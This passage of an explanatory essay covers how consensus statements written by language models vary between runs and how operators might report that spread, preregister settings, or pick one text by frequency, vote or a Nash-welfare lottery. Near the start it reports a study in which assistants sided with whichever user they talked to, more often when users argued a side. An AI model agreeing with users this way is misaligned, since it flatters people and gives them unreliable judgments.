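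Simulated critiques can fill the gap, but they add errors. Nogueira and colleagues' simulated users adapt to each reply, so their arguments differ from run to run, and some of the measured spread would come from the simulation. The model that revises the statement may also change it too readily in response to critiques. Nogueira and colleagues tested 13 assistants and measured how often each sided with whichever user it was talking to. The median rate rose from 50 to 79 percent when the simulated users argued for a side instead of asking for an opinion. Those users pressed one side for five turns, so a set of short critiques from people who disagree with each other would probably have a weaker effect.

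An operator can test the simulation on the one statement that people criticised. The software reruns the revision many times with the real critiques and many times with simulated ones, then compares how often each outcome occurs. If the real critiques lead to "keep" in 80 percent of runs and the simulated ones in 50 percent, the simulated critiques are a poor substitute, at least for that group. Even if the percentages match, the simulation may do worse on statements that nobody has criticised.

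## How to report the spread and choose one statement

After the reruns, the operator has to tell people how much the statements varied and give the group one of them. Either step can mislead people even if the measurements are sound.

### What an honest report contains

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, discuss the same problem in language models that label political texts. They treat a single run as one draw from a distribution and recommend reporting the distribution's centre and spread. They consider a replication successful if it recovers the same distribution, even if the outputs differ. This is a good test for a disputed group statement. In the voting-age example, two runs differ in policy 48 percent of the time, so one rerun that gives a different policy is little evidence against the report.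 Twenty runs with a clearly different split would be a reason to doubt it.

To check a report this way, a critic needs the question, the opinions, every prompt, the exact versions of both models and all the settings, including the tie-breaking rule. If participants don't want their opinions published, the operator can give them to an auditor. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) also asks for the date of the runs and an archive of the raw outputs, because companies change hosted models without announcing it. The report should state how many reruns there were, when that number was chosen, and whether any runs failed or were discarded.

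The results should start with the distribution of outcomes and an interval for each share, because the share of the most common outcome leaves out too much on its own. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), 19 model configurations answered questions about healthcare decisions ten times per condition. The median model gave its most common answer between 63 and 84 percent of the time, depending on the question. But if eight out of ten answers match, the other two could be close to them or at the opposite end of the scale. A group therefore needs to read the main alternatives in full. It also needs to know what stayed the same in every run, and who gains or loses support when the outcome changes.

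The intervals have to use the number of runs as the sample size. Twenty runs, each rated for five people, give 100 ratings, but *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises counting independent units, such as runs, instead of raw observations. Treating the 100 ratings as 100 runs would shrink the interval around a 70 percent share from 48–85 percent to 60–78 percent without adding any information.

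A short report on the twenty voting-age runs could read like this, with invented settings and dates:

> The organisers registered the settings on 2 March, before anyone had written an opinion, and planned 20 reruns. In each run, an open-weight model wrote 16 drafts at a temperature of 1 and a nucleus cut-off of 0.9, with the five opinions in a new random order for each draft. A second copy of the model predicted each person's agreement with each draft from 1 to 7, and the software returned the draft with the highest mean. It was set to break ties at random, but none occurred. All the runs took place on 9 March without a fixed seed; none failed, and the organisers discarded none. The archive contains the model, prompts, opinions, drafts and scores. In 14 runs (70 percent, 95 percent interval 48 to 85), the main policy was "The voting age should stay at 18." Five of these statements also promised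 a review after the next election. In four runs (20 percent, interval 8 to 42), it was "The voting age should stay at 18, and schools should teach more about elections." In two runs (10 percent, interval 3 to 30), it was "People should be able to vote in local elections from 16. The age for national elections should stay at 18." Two runs would return different policies about 48 percent of the time, but every statement kept the age for national elections at 18. Person 5's predicted agreement with the three policies is 2, 3 and 6, and person 1's is 6, 6 and 3. Predicted agreement is below the midpoint of the scale for person 5 in 18 runs, for person 4 in 14 and for person 1 in two. These predictions come from the model that selected the statements, so they may be too high, and no participant has confirmed them. The participants will vote on the three policies on 16 March.

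A report on the same runs could also be misleading even if every sentence in it were true. For example, it might say only that the system considered all five opinions and wrote that the voting age should stay at 18. Readers couldn't tell that three runs in ten gave something else.

Another version could present the best of many runs as typical. The civic education statement has the highest predicted mean, 4.8, but the system wrote it in only a fifth of the runs. An operator who wanted a lower voting age could do the same with the local elections statement. The system writes one in 10 percent of runs, so seven runs give a better than even chance of getting at least one, for about $14 at the prices assumed earlier.

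A third version might report that predicted agreement averaged 4.5 out of 7 and stayed between 4.4 and 4.8 in every run. This omits that two statements lower the voting age and that person 5's predicted agreement ranges from 2 to 6, so the result sounds more stable than it is.

### Registering the reruns

If a run costs $2, anyone can repeat it until they get the text they want. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, describes the same temptation in research. To demonstrate it, Vaccaro tested whether models show anchoring, in which an earlier number pulls a later estimate towards it. The results ranged from strong anchoring to its reverse across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices, so a researcher could have picked a combination to support almost any conclusion.

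Vaccaro proposes preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to a design before collecting data. The proposed template covers the model version, temperature, seeds, retry limits, rules for excluding responses and the history of pilot tests. Vaccaro quotes Horton and colleagues, who doubt that this is worthwhile when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that low cost is why registration is needed, because cost no longer discourages people from searching for a result. A harder objection to answer is that someone could try many designs and register only the one that worked. Disclosing the pilot history should reveal this, but Vaccaro concedes that dishonest people can lie about it.

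A consultation can partly avoid the problem if the organisers register the settings before anyone writes an opinion, because they then have no real opinions to test the settings on. They could still discard a set of reruns they didn't like, so it would help if an outside body received each output as the software produced it.

Registered settings can still be arbitrary, and another temperature might give a different split. Vaccaro suggests registering a range of settings together with a rule for combining the results. For a group statement, that could mean running the model twenty times at each of two temperatures and reporting both distributions.

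### Four ways to arrive at one text

The simplest approach is to publish the settings beforehand and run the pipeline once. This needs no extra computation, treats every group alike and prevents the operator from adjusting the settings to suit the result. That is probably enough when hundreds of small groups each need a text to start a discussion. But each group still gets a single draw from the 70–20–10 split. Registering a seed as well could help others check the draw, but wouldn't make it less arbitrary.

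Returning the most frequent outcome leaves much less to chance. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* did this with moves in strategic games. It took the most common of five answers as the model's decision and reported how often the answers agreed. At least four of GPT-5's five answers matched in 79 percent of scenarios, and in 5 percent no answer had a majority. This method works best when one outcome is much more common than the others. If the true shares in the voting-age example are 70, 20 and 10 percent, "keep" will be the most frequent outcome in about 99 percent of sets of twenty runs.

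However, the most frequent outcome here, plain "keep", also has the lowest predicted mean, 4.4. According to the predictions, three of the five people prefer the civic education version to plain "keep", one prefers plain "keep", and one is indifferent. Since the software picks the statement with the highest mean, plain "keep" probably won 14 times because the model had drafted nothing else in those batches. Its frequency would then reflect what the model tends to write more than what the group wants. Somebody also has to choose among the 14 texts, five of which promise a review.

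The participants could instead vote on the policies that the reruns produce, with each policy on the ballot once, however often it appeared. If they vote as predicted, civic education beats plain "keep" by 3 to 1 and local elections by 3 to 2. Voting is the best option when the reruns produce only a few distinct policies and people have time to read them. The Habermas Machine already asks participants to rank four winners, but a ballot based on four runs would leave out civic education 41 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for a ballot based on twenty runs.

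A vote gives power to whoever compiles the ballot, because that person decides whether the promise of a review is a separate option and which wording represents each policy. People also can't vote for a policy the model never drafted, unless they can add options themselves. A 3–2 vote may leave two people with a statement they dislike, although they know how it was chosen.

The remaining option is to declare the result a lottery and publish the probabilities. An operator who runs the pipeline once is already holding a lottery, so this may only mean disclosing it. The operator can also choose the probabilities deliberately, as Blair and Larson do.

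### A lottery that no coalition can improve on

Blair and Larson want a lottery in the ex-ante core, where "ex ante" means before the draw. Let *p* be a lottery over statements and *Uᵢ*(*p*) the utility that person *i* expects from it. A coalition *S* in a group of *n* people can block *p* if there is another lottery *q* such that

$$\frac{|S|}{n}\,U_i(q) \ge U_i(p) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } S,$$

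and the left-hand side is strictly larger for at least one member. The core contains every lottery that no coalition can block. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, explain the idea behind such guarantees as giving each person an equal share of the decision power, which members of a coalition can pool.

Suppose two people have to choose between "keep" and "lower". Person 1 values them at 6 and 0, and person 2 at 2 and 6. If the lottery returns "keep" with probability *p*, person 1 expects 6*p* and person 2 expects 6 − 4*p*. Nash welfare is the product of these two numbers, 6*p*(6 − 4*p*), which is highest at *p* = 0.75.

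| Chance of "keep" | Person 1 expects | Person 2 expects | Product | Can anyone block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, largest total | 6 | 2 | 12 | Person 2 |
| 90% | 5.4 | 2.4 | 12.96 | Person 2 |
| 75%, largest product | 4.5 | 3 | 13.5 | No |
| 60%, largest minimum | 3.6 | 3.6 | 12.96 | No |

Each person is half the group and so controls half the probability. Person 2 could put that half on "lower", which is worth 3 to them even if the other half is worth nothing, so they can block any lottery worth less than 3 to them. Person 1 can do the same with "keep". The core therefore contains every lottery that gives "keep" a 50 to 75 percent chance. *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods* (Fain, Munagala and Shah, 2018) describes Nash welfare as a natural compromise between the largest total and the largest minimum. Here Nash welfare gives "keep" a 75 percent chance, which is between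 the 100 percent that maximizes the total and the 60 percent that maximizes the minimum.

The lottery with the highest Nash welfare is always in the core. Maximising the product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the expected utilities. At the maximum, shifting a little probability towards another lottery *q* can't increase that sum, which implies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{U_i(q)}{U_i(p)} \le n$$

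If a coalition *S* could block *p* with *q*, this ratio would be at least *n*/|*S*| for every member and larger for one of them. The members' ratios alone would then add up to more than *n*, which is impossible. In *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*, Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues (2026) call a lottery proportionally fair if it satisfies the inequality for every *q*, and show that this is equivalent to maximising Nash welfare.

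To apply this to text, Blair and Larson need each person's utility for every possible statement. They use the probability that a model prompted with the person's opinion would write exactly that statement. This is a rough stand-in for approval. Suppose two statements are each 100 tokens long, and the model gives every token a probability of 0.6 in the first and 0.5 in the second. The first then has over 80 million times the utility of the second for that person, even if they differ only in style.

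There are also far too many possible statements to compare, so Blair and Larson group tokens into blocks and consider only the texts those blocks can form. The guarantee then holds relative to that smaller set. They prove that, in the worst case, there is no limit to how much this restriction can reduce Nash welfare.

### Why ordinary noise is different

Nobody designs the probabilities in an ordinary pipeline, so nothing guarantees each person a share. In the two-person case, changing the temperature could raise the chance of "keep" from 75 to 90 percent, which would let person 2 block the lottery. In Blair and Larson's test on a toy tree with 81 possible texts, no coalition could ever block the Nash lottery, but a lottery that gave every text equal probability became steadily easier to block as the simulated people's preferences became more polarised.

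A split produced by ordinary noise can still be in the core by luck. If ratings of 1 to 7 are worth 0 to 6, no coalition can block the 70–20–10 split in the voting-age example. The Nash lottery for the same ratings instead gives civic education 63 percent and local elections 37 percent, and never returns plain "keep". Both lotteries are in the core, so being in the core doesn't determine how often each statement should come up.

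Even a lottery in the core can leave someone with a statement they dislike. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) explains that ex-ante fairness depends on expected utilities, while ex-post fairness must hold for every result of the draw. In the two-person case with a 75 percent chance of "keep", the worse-off person has an expected utility of 3 before the draw. Afterwards, the less satisfied person has a utility of 2 if "keep" is drawn and 0 if "lower" is drawn, which averages 1.5. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) gives an example of a far wider gap, in which an allocation is envy-free before the draw but has less than a 1 percent chance of being envy-free afterwards. Another allocation is not envy-free before the draw but has a 99 percent chance of being envy-free afterwards.

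The theory also assumes that no option harms anyone. Cookson and colleagues show that the core stops making sense when the options are harms, because whatever a coalition chooses also affects everyone else. Blair and Larson's utilities are probabilities and can't be negative, so a statement that insults someone still counts as slightly good for that person.

People may reject a lottery even when they have no better way to choose. In experiments reported in *Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010), participants strongly opposed settling a dilemma with a coin toss even when they agreed that no argument favoured either side. *A deterministic electoral system satisfying Arrow's four conditions* (2025) raises a more practical objection, based on its author's experience with voters, that someone who dislikes the result of a draw could discard it and draw again. *Randomization and Fair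 Judgment in Law and Science* (2020) contrasts the Vietnam War draft lotteries, drawn in public from a transparent urn, with jury selection by computer programs whose code was never published. A group could hold a similar public draw by numbering the statements, publishing the list and drawing a numbered ball in front of everyone.

Lotteries are easiest to defend when a group makes many small decisions, because the effects of luck average out over time. *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus* (2020) attributes their proportional fairness to this averaging. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) suggest lotteries for coworkers deciding where to have lunch, but expect one for the US presidency to be highly controversial. The rule they study, maximal lotteries, picks an option with certainty when it beats every other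 option head-to-head. In the voting-age example, it would pick civic education if people vote as predicted.

### Should the statement bind the group?

How much chance a group can accept depends on what the statement is for. If it opens a discussion, people can read the alternatives and carry on, but if it is binding, chance may decide a question such as whether 16-year-olds can vote in local elections. Tessler and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that an opaque and unpredictable system can undermine the legitimacy of its output. They see the Habermas Machine's statements as proposals for participants to criticise, change and then approve or reject, and say the system is not intended to make binding policy on its own.

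Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine's design works against this. On this view, its legitimacy depends entirely on producing an agreement, it can't conclude that people are unable to agree, and its final statement is meant to end the debate. Publishing the spread answers part of the criticism, because it is harder to present one text as the only thing the group agreed on when other runs produced different texts. But the process still has no way to report disagreement. All twenty voting-age statements are worded as the view of the whole group, even though person 5 is predicted to dislike 18 of them. Adding "none of these" to the ballot would at least let the group reject them all.

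Revel and Pénigaud (2025) go further in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, the paper that uses the term "will matrix", and argue that a collective will has no form independent of the procedure used to find it. If so, more reruns would only describe the procedure more precisely, and the spread would not be like a poll's margin of error, which surrounds a true figure for the population. Revel and Pénigaud compare the outputs to compasses that help a group find its way, and they call treating them as binding "profoundly disempowering". People can see how their votes are counted in a ballot, but they can't check that a language model gave their opinion equal weight, and nobody can hold the model responsible. Blair and Larson cite this argument and recommend treating their own statements as material for discussion until researchers understand the methods better.

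Chance can matter even when a statement is only advisory. The opinion shifts in the Habermas Machine experiments suggest that such a statement may still influence people.

Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the willingness of people who didn't get their way to accept a decision as legitimate. Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, tested a way to strengthen it in a randomised experiment with 181 people. Some used a display that arranged participants by their predicted support for a policy and let users hear about the experiences behind those participants' views. All the participants saw decisions that went against their stated preferences, but those who used the display rated the process as more legitimate and reported more trust. The display didn't consistently make them more willing to engage with the others.

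That is encouraging for operators who want to show people where a statement came from, but the experiment didn't test how people react to learning that another run could have favored their view. The charity discussions with AI facilitators also showed that higher trust doesn't prove a process is fair.
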